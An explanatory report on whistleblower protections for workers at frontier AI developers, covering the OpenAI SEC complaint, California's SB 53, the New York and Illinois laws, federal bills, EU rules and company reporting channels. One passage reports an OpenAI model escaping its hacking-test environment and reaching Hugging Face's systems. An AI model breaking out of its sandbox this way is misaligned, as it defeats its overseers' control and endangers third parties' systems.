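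Most AI risks broke no law, but the complaint avoided this problem by relying on an SEC rule. Under that rule, nobody may hinder a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The contract itself can therefore be the violation, so the whistleblowers did not have to show that any AI system was unlawful or even dangerous. Bloch-Wehba had noticed technology workers using securities law in this way before.

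KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's firm, lists four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves broke securities law.
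- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

If the allegations were right, the requirement to ask permission before talking to the government was probably the most damaging for safety, because employees would have to reveal a report to the people it may concern. Kohn also told the Post that the agreements threatened employees with prosecution under trade secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities, although the 2016 immunity protects people who make such reports in confidence.

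KKC asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and require it to tell past and present employees about their right to report. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not determine whether it had opened an investigation.

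A fine alone might not have changed much. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer who had won a $27 million settlement for Google employees over confidentiality agreements, told the Post that employers had learned leaks can cost far more than litigation. A company that reasons this way will accept an occasional settlement to keep its employees silent. Requiring it to tell every employee about the right to report would probably do more than a fine, because an unlawful clause still deters people who believe it binds them.

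The day before it published the complaint, the Post had reported that OpenAI rushed the safety tests of its model GPT-4o to meet a release date in May. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Grassley (2024) cited both articles and the open letter when he wrote to Altman on 1 August. He asked for the revised agreements, the number of times since 2023 that employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and the company's answer to each request. A low number could have meant that employees had nothing to report or that they were afraid to ask, so the company's answers would have been more informative than the count.

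By the end of 2024 whistleblowing had become a standard topic in surveys of expert opinion. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), several experts said whistleblower protections were useful against all the risks they considered, and several wanted regulation to require them rather than leave them to companies. Others doubted that the protections would work, because employers in other industries had retaliated against whistleblowers despite them. One suggestion was to protect contractors and outside evaluators as well. The signatories of the open letter had asked to protect only current and former employees, although outside evaluators may be the first to see a dangerous test result.

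## Which dangers and which workers the new laws cover

By July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had each enacted a law on frontier developers, and members of Congress had proposed several more. The drafters had to decide how to protect someone who warns of a danger when no law has been broken, a problem that most older statutes for private employees had not addressed. They also had to decide whose warnings to protect. California gives different rights to a safety researcher, a software engineer and an outside tester, though all three may notice the same danger.

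### How to define a reportable danger

Legislators can protect reports that a company has broken the law, as California's general statute already did. Judges are used to this test, and an employee can look up what the law requires, but it leaves out dangers that no law prohibits.

Laws can also protect reports that a company has broken its own published safety policy. By 2025 the major developers were voluntarily publishing such policies, which described how they would test new models and what they would do about dangerous results. An engineer can compare the policy with what her colleagues did, without working out how many people the model might harm. But a company can avoid such reports by promising very little, so Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, urged the California working group to recommend instead the test in the federal act of 1989, which covers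 reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public.

The Institute for Law & AI wanted AI laws to use that test for anyone who believed in good faith that they were reporting such a danger, and to cover dangers to national security as well. It also wanted the laws to protect contractors and unpaid advisers. It suggested that legislators could protect only reports to a designated government office if companies were worried about their trade secrets.

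Bommasani and colleagues were less precise in the working group's final report, published in June 2025. They accepted that conduct could be dangerous without being illegal, and suggested that legislators might borrow the idea of good-faith reporting from cybersecurity. They also saw "stronger accountability benefits" in protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

The most detailed advice came from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, an advocacy group that helps insiders find lawyers and campaigns for stronger laws. Its guide, by Ganz and Koch (2026) in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommends protecting reports of danger to the public however the danger arises. As a fallback, Ganz and Koch would accept a threshold of mass casualties or very large damage, provided the law did not list the ways the harm must arise. They would protect former employees, job applicants, board members,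 contractors and the staff of outside evaluators, as well as close relatives who might suffer retaliation. They write as campaigners and say little about what such wide coverage might cost companies.

Two of their recommendations address problems peculiar to AI safety work. Under the first, a belief would count as reasonable if someone with similar expertise would have held it in the same position, since a layperson may see nothing alarming in a test result that worries a specialist. The second would protect "duty speech", meaning reports that are part of a person's job. Otherwise a company could argue that a tester who reported a dangerous result was only doing her job, not whistleblowing.

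### California's first bill

State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047, California's first bill on frontier models, which the legislature passed in 2024. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), it would have protected whistleblowers at AI developers and their contractors, which was one reason Daniel Kokotajlo supported it. The San Francisco Public Press reports that it would also have covered advisers and board members.

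An insider needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was violating the act or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", even if nobody had broken a law. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. The bill set a high threshold for the danger but covered a wide range of people.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes his veto message at length, and the quoted passage does not criticize the whistleblower protections. After the veto, Newsom appointed the working group. Wiener drew on its report for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in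 September 2025.

### Two protections in one Californian law

SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives employees two different protections, and some of its critics have confused them.

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers every employee in California, already protected reports of any violation of law, so each new duty that SB 53 imposes on developers gives their employees something new to report. The bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report certain serious incidents to the state and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the company must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk.

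Breaking the framework is therefore a violation of law, so METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes violations of a developer's published safety policy among the things that any California-based employee may report. SB 53 gives a company's own promises legal force, but it also has the weakness that Bullock and Arnold saw in relying on company policies. The framework must address ten topics, including testing and cybersecurity, but the Assembly committee noted that the bill did not prescribe any particular standards. As a result, employees have little to report if their company promises only "appropriate" testing.

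The other protection is for "covered employees" only, and it does not require a violation. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public as a result of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

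- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The thresholds depend more on the size of the possible harm than on its likelihood. An employee who is almost certain that a model will kill 40 people in one incident can't use this protection, but one who sees a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths might be able to, if a court regards 1% as a material risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* predicted that such calculations would deter employees from reporting, because the harm from a new technology is very hard to estimate. It noted that New York's general law covers serious danger to even one person.

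The institute also found that if a model endangered hundreds of people at different times and in different ways, there might be no single incident, and that a cyberattack directed by a human would not count, however large. The cyberattack that Bullock and Arnold imagined in 2025 would probably remain outside the danger protection, because a user directed the model and the damage was only tens of millions of dollars. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

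In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of the environment in which the company was testing its hacking ability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) thought it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned a government body beforehand. Her warning would have fitted SB 53's descriptions of an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from control. But she would also have needed good grounds to think that the damage might exceed $1 billion or that more than 50 people might be killed or badly hurt.

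### Who counts as a covered employee

Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and certain thefts of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The institute thought a court might count everyone who works on information security as covered, because the Labor Code's definition of an incident includes thefts that cause only loss of property. A court might instead limit coverage to the safety team, or to the few members of it who work on catastrophic risks. Until a court decides, many employees can't be sure whether they are covered.

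The definition also creates a problem with duty speech, meaning reports that employees make as part of their job. Covered employees are people whose job is to deal with risk, so many of their warnings will fall into this category. Section 1102.5 expressly protects duty speech that reports violations, but SB 53 has no similar wording for reports of danger. An employer could argue in court that this difference leaves such warnings unprotected.

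Neither protection covers contractors, although frontier developers often use them to test models for dangerous abilities. The institute suggested that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee. The staff of an independent evaluation company would find that harder. SB 53 also does not mention former employees, who made up most of the signatories of the 2024 letter calling for a right to warn.

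### The amendments of September 2025

Earlier versions of SB 53 covered more people. The version that the Institute for Law & AI reviewed in 2025 included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, and the institute called its coverage of people "close to ideal". Between 2 and 5 September, shortly before the final votes, amendments removed contractors and limited the protection for reporting dangers to employees in safety roles. The Assembly committee listed the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The version the institute reviewed was narrower than the final law in one respect, because it set a higher threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured.

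Several early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower scope threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause enough damage. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, published by Tech Policy Press, predicted that the law's many qualifications would make lawsuits long and expensive.

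The Public Press concluded that the law gives a misleading impression of broad protection. It is right about contractors, and right that only a small group is protected when reporting dangers. Its claim that employees are protected mainly after someone has been hurt is mistaken, because covered employees may report a danger before then. It relied on the definition of a critical safety incident, most kinds of which do involve actual harm, but SB 53 uses that definition to decide which employees are covered and what companies must report to the state. Rosenberg's objection is also too strong, because the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the risk exists, not proof that it will cause a disaster.

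Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. He said that if too many people had the protections, many more might use them unfairly. He also took seriously the companies' concerns that whistleblowers might expose their trade secrets or drag them "in public or in private". Asked about the late changes, Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to say who had been involved. Wiener called the law "a very bold new step" because it protected reports about unsafe practices that might be legal. Such protection was new for AI, though the Public Press noted that it had long existed in aviation and on the railways.

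Gandhi's argument about trade secrets is weaker than it may seem. SB 53 does not expressly protect disclosures to the public, and it exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. It could have protected contractors who reported a danger to the Attorney General without letting them tell a newspaper or a rival. The institute saw a better reason for the limit, which is that people who work on safety are likely to make better-informed reports. That may justify giving them extra rights, but it is a poor reason to exclude outside testers, who may know as much about a model's dangers as anyone on the company's staff.

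### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which will take effect on 1 January 2027, appears to have no whistleblower protections of its own. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and a further amendment, signed in March 2026, brought it into line with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. METR's summary treats the two laws' obligations, including whistleblower protections, as nearly the same. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions these protections only in the California and Illinois laws, and the Public Press reported that New York would rely on its existing whistleblower law.

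People at AI companies in New York probably lose little by not having California's provisions, which are narrower than New York's general whistleblower law. That law protects workers, including contractors, who reasonably believe that they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It has no threshold of 50 people and does not limit the ways in which the harm can arise.

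Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, uses California's definition of a covered employee and the same thresholds. It was the third law in what *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes as an apparently coordinated set. An earlier Illinois bill would have included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk of critical harm.

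But the state's general Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger, and SB 315 leaves that protection in place. An engineer in Chicago who fears that a model could kill 20 people can therefore rely on the general act. She does not have to work in safety, and her belief must be honest but does not have to be reasonable. SB 315 also amends the general act to protect employees who in good faith report any violation of the new law.

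### Proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) in May 2025. It would protect employees of AI companies who report a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Including national security would help someone in the position of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose memo warned that OpenAI was badly protected against foreign spies. Sayidali and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the AI Whistleblower Initiative's guide, considered the bill the strongest of the federal proposals.

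In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this version also covers contractors. When they wrote in August 2026, Congress had enacted neither the bill nor the amendment.

A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would protect employees who report violations of federal AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum does not mention any protection in it for reporting dangers that break no law. The draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws of general application. If courts decided that the suspension included the whistleblower provisions of SB 53, covered employees in California would lose their right to report dangers that break no law. Employees in New York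 and Illinois would keep that right because those states' general laws provide it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The usual threshold is 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's. The act relies on the 2019 whistleblower directive to protect people who report breaches. The directive protects them only if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. It also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if the conduct is not strictly unlawful.

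OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. METR notes that the signatories have agreed not to retaliate against workers who report information about systemic risks to the authorities, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Systemic risks include harmful manipulation, which the American state laws leave out. But the promise not to retaliate is a company's commitment under the code, whereas employees whose contracts fall under EU law can enforce the directive in court.

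The table compares the main laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | People covered | Danger they may report even if no law is broken | Belief required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Employees, contractors, advisers, board members | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Reasonable cause |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Reasonable cause |
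| California's general law | All employees | None | Reasonable cause |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Substantial and specific danger | Reasonable belief |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Reasonable cause |
| Illinois's general law | All employees | Substantial and specific danger | Good faith |
| S.1792 (proposed) | Employees; also contractors in the 2026 amendment | Substantial and specific danger, including to national security | Reasonable belief |
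| Great American AI Act (draft) | Employees | None | Reasonable belief |
| EU AI Act and directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others | None, but conduct that defeats a rule's purpose counts as a breach | Reasonable grounds |

### An engineer and a missing test

Suppose an engineer maintains the computers on which a large Californian developer trains and tests its models. In its framework, the company promises to test before each release whether the new model can help people make biological weapons. She sees from the computer records that nobody ran the test on a model the company released last week. She does not work on safety and does not know what the test would have found.

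Before 2026 she would have had little protection, because the company had broken a promise but probably no law.

Under SB 53 she can report that the company has broken its framework. She doesn't have to be a covered employee or show that the model is dangerous. If the company's published report on the model implies that the company ran the test, she can report a misleading statement too. The company has 30 days to publish and justify a change to its framework, so it might reply that it had dropped the test before the release. Even if that is true, the law protects her as long as she had reasonable cause to believe what she reported.

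Small changes to the facts could remove this protection. If the company's revenue were below $500 million, it would have no duty to publish or follow a framework. If the promise appeared only in a blog post, she would have to argue that the post was a materially false statement about how the company managed catastrophic risk. The company could answer that it had meant the promise when it made it. If she worked for a contractor, California's whistleblower laws would probably not protect her.

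SB 1047 would have protected her more securely. It would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, so skipping the assessment would have been a violation regardless of what the company had promised. The bill would also have protected contractors.

Outside California, protection depends partly on the date. In New York, once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, a company that breaks its framework will violate state law, and the general whistleblower law will protect an employee or contractor who reports the violation. In Illinois, most of SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but the duty to have and follow a framework begins in January 2028. During 2027, an engineer there could report that the company had misled the public about the test, or that the release was dangerous.

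In the EU, the engineer could argue that releasing the model without the test breached the AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks. She might not know, though, that her company had promised a test. Signatories of the code must give their framework to the European AI Office, but they must publish a summary only if that is necessary to manage the risk, and the code encourages but does not require them to explain the framework to their staff.

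S.1792 might help her less than its broad wording suggests. No federal law required the test, so she would have to show that she reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger. A missing test is weak evidence of such a danger, because nobody knows what it would have shown. Her case would be stronger if the previous model had come close to failing the test.

If the company had promised nothing, run the test and released the model despite an alarming result, the engineer would have no broken framework to report, but the result would be evidence of a specific danger. S.1792 would then fit her case well. SB 53 would protect a covered employee who reported the result, but probably not her. A law that protected all staff who reported either failures of process or dangers that break no law would protect her in both cases.

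### Trivial and ideological reports

Opponents of broad wording fear that employees will misuse it. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post published while the bill was pending, says some people called the bill the "Can't Fire AI Doomers Act" (doomers are people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe). The post argues that terms such as "loss of control" and "no meaningful human oversight" are so vague that an employee facing dismissal could easily make a claim, and that companies would feel pressure to settle even weak claims.

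The concern is reasonable, since many AI researchers think advanced AI could be disastrous. But that general belief does not count as a specific danger under the federal test. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have applied the test for decades without requiring the danger to be catastrophic.

A catastrophe threshold may not keep out ideological reports either, because someone who fears human extinction can easily imagine more than 50 deaths. The threshold does exclude some well-supported warnings about smaller harms, such as one with solid evidence that a model could kill ten people. The need for specific evidence excludes speculation more than the threshold does.

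A law that protects only reports of legal violations can still protect trivial ones. SB 53 requires developers to state which languages each new frontier model supports. As the law is written, any employee is protected for reporting that a company left out a language. But an engineer outside the safety team has no clear protection for reporting a danger to thousands of people if no law has been broken.

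Ganz and Koch would make the whistleblower's motive irrelevant. That seems right, because a missing test is equally important whether the engineer who reports it admires or hates the company. Broad wording will still produce some weak reports, which officials and companies will have to spend time on. New York and Illinois already use such wording for employees in every industry, and *More on SB 53* cites no abuse of it there. From January 2027 California's Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual report on the warnings received from covered employees, which may show how many had substance.

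## Where a concern can be reported

The engineer in the earlier example noticed that her company had released a model without a promised test of whether it could help people make biological weapons. She can raise this inside the company, take it to a public authority, or seek help from an outside adviser or a journalist. Her report will achieve little unless it reaches someone who understands it and has the power to act.

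### Two procedures at OpenAI

OpenAI has the most detailed published whistleblowing policy of any frontier developer. It released a three-page version in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. The policy covers contractors and interns as well as employees. They can report a concern to a manager, to the legal, personnel or compliance teams, or through the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that the compliance team manages. OpenAI tells staff that it cannot trace anonymous reports but can ask the sender questions through the hotline.

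OpenAI (2026) treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents and interviews the people involved, and the person who reported it normally hears back within 30 days. A safety concern follows another path:

1. The compliance team discusses the concern with specialists in the subject.
2. They consider whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information.
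3. They may conclude that it is a business or policy decision in the proper hands. Otherwise they may take it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee.
4. The compliance team tells the person when the review is over.

OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadlines for it. It also warns that some employees will be dissatisfied, because people can disagree about safety in good faith. The warning is fair, but under this process a concern can stop at the third step without anyone re-examining the danger. If senior managers had seen an alarming test result and released the model anyway, a tester who objected might learn only that the right people had made the decision.

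The missing test could fall under either procedure. OpenAI lists failure to follow its safety framework as a safety concern, but it treats intentional violations of its safety policies and any violation of law as misconduct. The engineer probably doesn't know whether anyone skipped the test on purpose. However, California now requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so she could argue that the company broke the law and that she is entitled to an investigation.

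The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) had sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. One improvement is that the compliance team now coordinates reports. AIWI had objected to the large role of the legal team, whose duty is to protect the company. But employees still have no stated right to appeal, and it is unclear whether they could enforce OpenAI's promise not to retaliate where no statute protects them.

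### What the other developers have published

Around the end of 2025, Anthropic became the second major developer to publish a whistleblowing policy. It covers breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic states that it considers internal reports of such breaches legally protected from retaliation. AIWI wanted to know the legal basis for that statement and how far the whistleblowing policy covers research partners and contractors. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists separate channels for outsiders, including bounty programmes, a form for reporting security flaws and an email address for safety problems.

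Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025 and had not explained why, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of an index that grades AI companies on safety. Its staff and contractors rely on Google's code of conduct, which describes where to report and forbids retaliation. An earlier edition found that Meta also referred to its policy in a code of conduct and ran a hotline. When the institute asked xAI why its policy was private, xAI answered that the policy applied only to xAI employees, according to the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). This is a weak reason, since people deciding whether to work there might want to read the policy first.

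In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign to get all these policies published, with more than 35 signatories, including Transparency International and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. *Call on AI Companies* sets out two requests. Companies should publish their full policies, including who investigates reports and how long that takes. They should then publish results, such as how many reports they received, how many people complained of retaliation, and whether employees trust the system.

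Of the six target companies, only OpenAI had published its policy when the campaign began. Anthropic later published its own, but Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had not done so by early 2026. The news site Transformer reported in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI has not named the company.

Publishing a policy helps employees who are afraid to ask about it. One insider told AIWI it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the company's procedures. A former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken training on the procedures. These are anonymous remarks from people who chose to talk to a campaign group, so they don't show how common the fear is.

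The second request has had less success. In November 2025 all eight companies in the index scored zero both for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems worked and for offering a formal right of appeal (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025)). Other industries do better. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

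### Scores for speak-up culture

The research organisation SaferAI scored the commitments in 12 AI companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, including "speak-up culture" (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A score of 0% meant the framework did not mention the subject, and 100% meant it met the highest possible standard. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

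Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90% for speak-up culture. Both companies' frameworks provided for anonymous reports, and Anthropic also promised a route to the board for reports about the officer in charge of its framework. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, OpenAI 25%, and most of the other companies 10% or less.

These figures are a poor guide to where an employee can speak safely. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, so OpenAI lost marks because its framework doesn't promise not to retaliate, although its separate policy does. xAI scored three times as high as OpenAI while keeping its policy private. The researchers acknowledged that companies may break their promises, and noted that xAI had released a model without the documentation it had promised. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced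 the version of its framework that the researchers had scored.

### The channel that California requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have an internal channel for reporting concerns. Covered employees, whose work concerns the risk of serious safety incidents, must be able to use it anonymously. According to AIWI, the company must also update the person who reported the concern every month during an investigation, report to its officers and directors every quarter, and notify employees of their rights. Complaints about senior leaders need a separate channel.

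The quarterly reports may matter most, because they make it harder for a manager to hide a concern and for directors to claim they never heard of it. OpenAI's policy doesn't mention the monthly updates or the quarterly reports, though AIWI noted that the company may provide them in practice. But OpenAI goes further than the law by opening its hotline to all staff.

No statute can guarantee a whistleblower's anonymity. If only five people had access to a test result, managers who read the report can guess who sent it. The engineer is harder to identify, because many people may be able to see the computer records she used.

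### California's two offices

Employees in California can report concerns to the Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline and enforces SB 53. Companies report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, this office also receives confidential summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An employee's warning and the company's account of the same danger may therefore reach different offices, which would have to compare them to notice a contradiction.

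The state depends heavily on such warnings. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks. It expects enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a government body needs to handle safety information: security, technical competence, the resources and legal power to respond, and independence. The Attorney General clearly has the legal power. The technical competence the office needs depends on the report. A lawyer can establish from records that nobody ran a promised test, but would need expert help to judge whether a test result was alarming.

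*Trust but Verify*, a review of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, concluded that California would have to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and make sure it received enough information about serious incidents (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years, according to the review, include how officials sort this information. The state is recruiting from the same small pool of experts as the companies it oversees. One member of the review's writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic, and one of the group's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

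Governor Newsom had already asked for stronger oversight before the review appeared. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes an executive order of 18 September that gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend measures such as wider incident reporting, compulsory independent checks and auditors based inside companies. Two days after that deadline, the state announced next steps in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). An auditor inside the company could help an engineer who doesn't trust the hotline, as long as the company didn't control the auditor's job.

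California has not yet published official figures on how many reports it has received. The law firm ZwillGen notes that both offices must produce annual summaries from 1 January 2027. The public can't request the employees' reports, so these summaries may be all that outsiders see.

### The European AI Office

In the European Union, people can report breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Transformer reported that a secure reporting tool opened in November 2025. The AI Office receives the safety frameworks of companies that signed the EU's code of practice, so its staff can compare a report with what the company promised. An official in California would have to rely on the published framework, which may leave out details.

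Employees can also go to national authorities. OpenAI tells its staff in Ireland, for example, that they may report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, the data protection regulator or the central bank. These bodies suit complaints about privacy or finance better than a warning about biological weapons, which they would probably have to pass on. The AI Office has apparently not published how many reports its tool has received, so it is too early to judge whether the office can handle them well.

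### Advisers, pooled reports and the press

An employee who is unsure whether a concern is serious, or whether the law protects her, may want advice before she tells anyone in authority. AIWI, hosted by a German whistleblowing charity, directs people to lawyers who work for free and offers grants towards legal defence costs. Its Third Opinion service lets an insider anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. AIWI and the insider choose the experts together. The engineer could ask how much it matters if a developer skips this kind of test, but the answer would be general because the expert wouldn't know what the model could do.

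Psst, a nonprofit for technology workers, addresses the fear of being the only person to speak. It runs an online safe where people can deposit what they know, and its lawyers look for deposits about the same problem so that the people behind them can come forward together. A simple calculation shows when this is likely to work. Suppose each person who knows of a problem has a one-in-five chance of making a deposit, independently of the others. If 50 people know, at least two of them will almost certainly do so. If only five know, the chance is

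1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 26%.

Pooling therefore suits problems that many employees can see, such as a pattern of rushed releases. It works much less well for a secret test result, and waiting for a second deposit could be harmful if the danger is urgent.

Journalists can create pressure when officials don't act, but they can't compel a company to hand over documents, and the law protects their sources less. OpenAI counts leaks to the media as misconduct. In an appendix for EU staff, it explains that European law may protect a public disclosure if earlier reports led to no appropriate action in time, if the danger is imminent or obvious, or if going to an authority would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, wrote that almost all of them had tried an official channel before approaching the press.

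### Whether to report internally first

Companies would like to hear about problems before outsiders do. OpenAI argues that colleagues are often best placed to discuss safety concerns because such concerns take a lot of context to understand. A manager who didn't know that the team had skipped a test could have it run the same day. AIWI cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines. The study doesn't prove that reporting reduced the fines, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

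Most whistleblowers report a concern within their organisation first. Three-quarters of those who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had first tried to resolve the matter internally, according to its 2021 report to Congress. The share among all whistleblowers is probably higher, because the figure leaves out everyone who reported internally and went no further.

The National Whistleblower Center, a campaign group, nevertheless generally advises people to avoid internal channels, particularly those run by company lawyers. AIWI cites research by Kohn and others in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. That figure alone does not show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting. If about 90% of all whistleblowers report internally, they would account for about 90% of the cases even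 if the risks were equal.

A better legal argument for reporting outside the company early comes from the *Digital Realty* case, in which the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who raises a securities concern only inside the company could therefore lack that protection.

A legal duty to report internally before going to a regulator would therefore do more harm than good. Most employees already start with their managers, so the duty would mainly affect those who have a reason not to, such as a worry that a manager might destroy evidence. OpenAI accepts this in its own policy, which lets staff go to an outside authority without telling the company. The case for trying other channels first is stronger when an employee is considering going public, because publication can't be undone.

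### Reporting without spreading secrets

The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. In a statement published with its revised whistleblower policy, OpenAI (2026) cited national security and said that current and former employees may not reveal its trade secrets except in protected disclosures.

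Some reports contain information that is dangerous no matter who has it. A report on whether a model can help make biological weapons might include the model's most useful answers, which a thief could use without access to the model. Kolt and colleagues warned that criminals could intercept safety reports and that even the intended recipients might misuse them.

Kolt and colleagues' remedy, designed for reports by companies, is to send different information to different recipients. Only governments would receive details of how developers build their models, while other developers and independent experts would learn about risks and safeguards. A report on an incident would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's design, training methods and data. They also suggested that specialised biosecurity and cybersecurity agencies might be the best recipients for information in their fields.

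Insiders can apply the same idea. The engineer can tell the Attorney General which test is missing and when the company released the model, without copying any test questions. If officials need the questions, they can demand them from the company and arrange secure storage. A tester who wants to report an alarming result has a harder task, because officials may not believe her without seeing some of the evidence. She needs a recipient with secure facilities and scientific expertise, and a general hotline may have neither. Providing such a recipient is a better response to concerns about secrecy than opposing protection for reports to the government.

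### When companies must report on themselves

Governments can also require companies to report dangers. Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to disclose test results, accidents, near misses, and cases in which safety procedures failed or staff did not follow them. The last category would include the missing test. A company can supply far more information than one employee can, because it has the complete records and can report regularly in a standard form.

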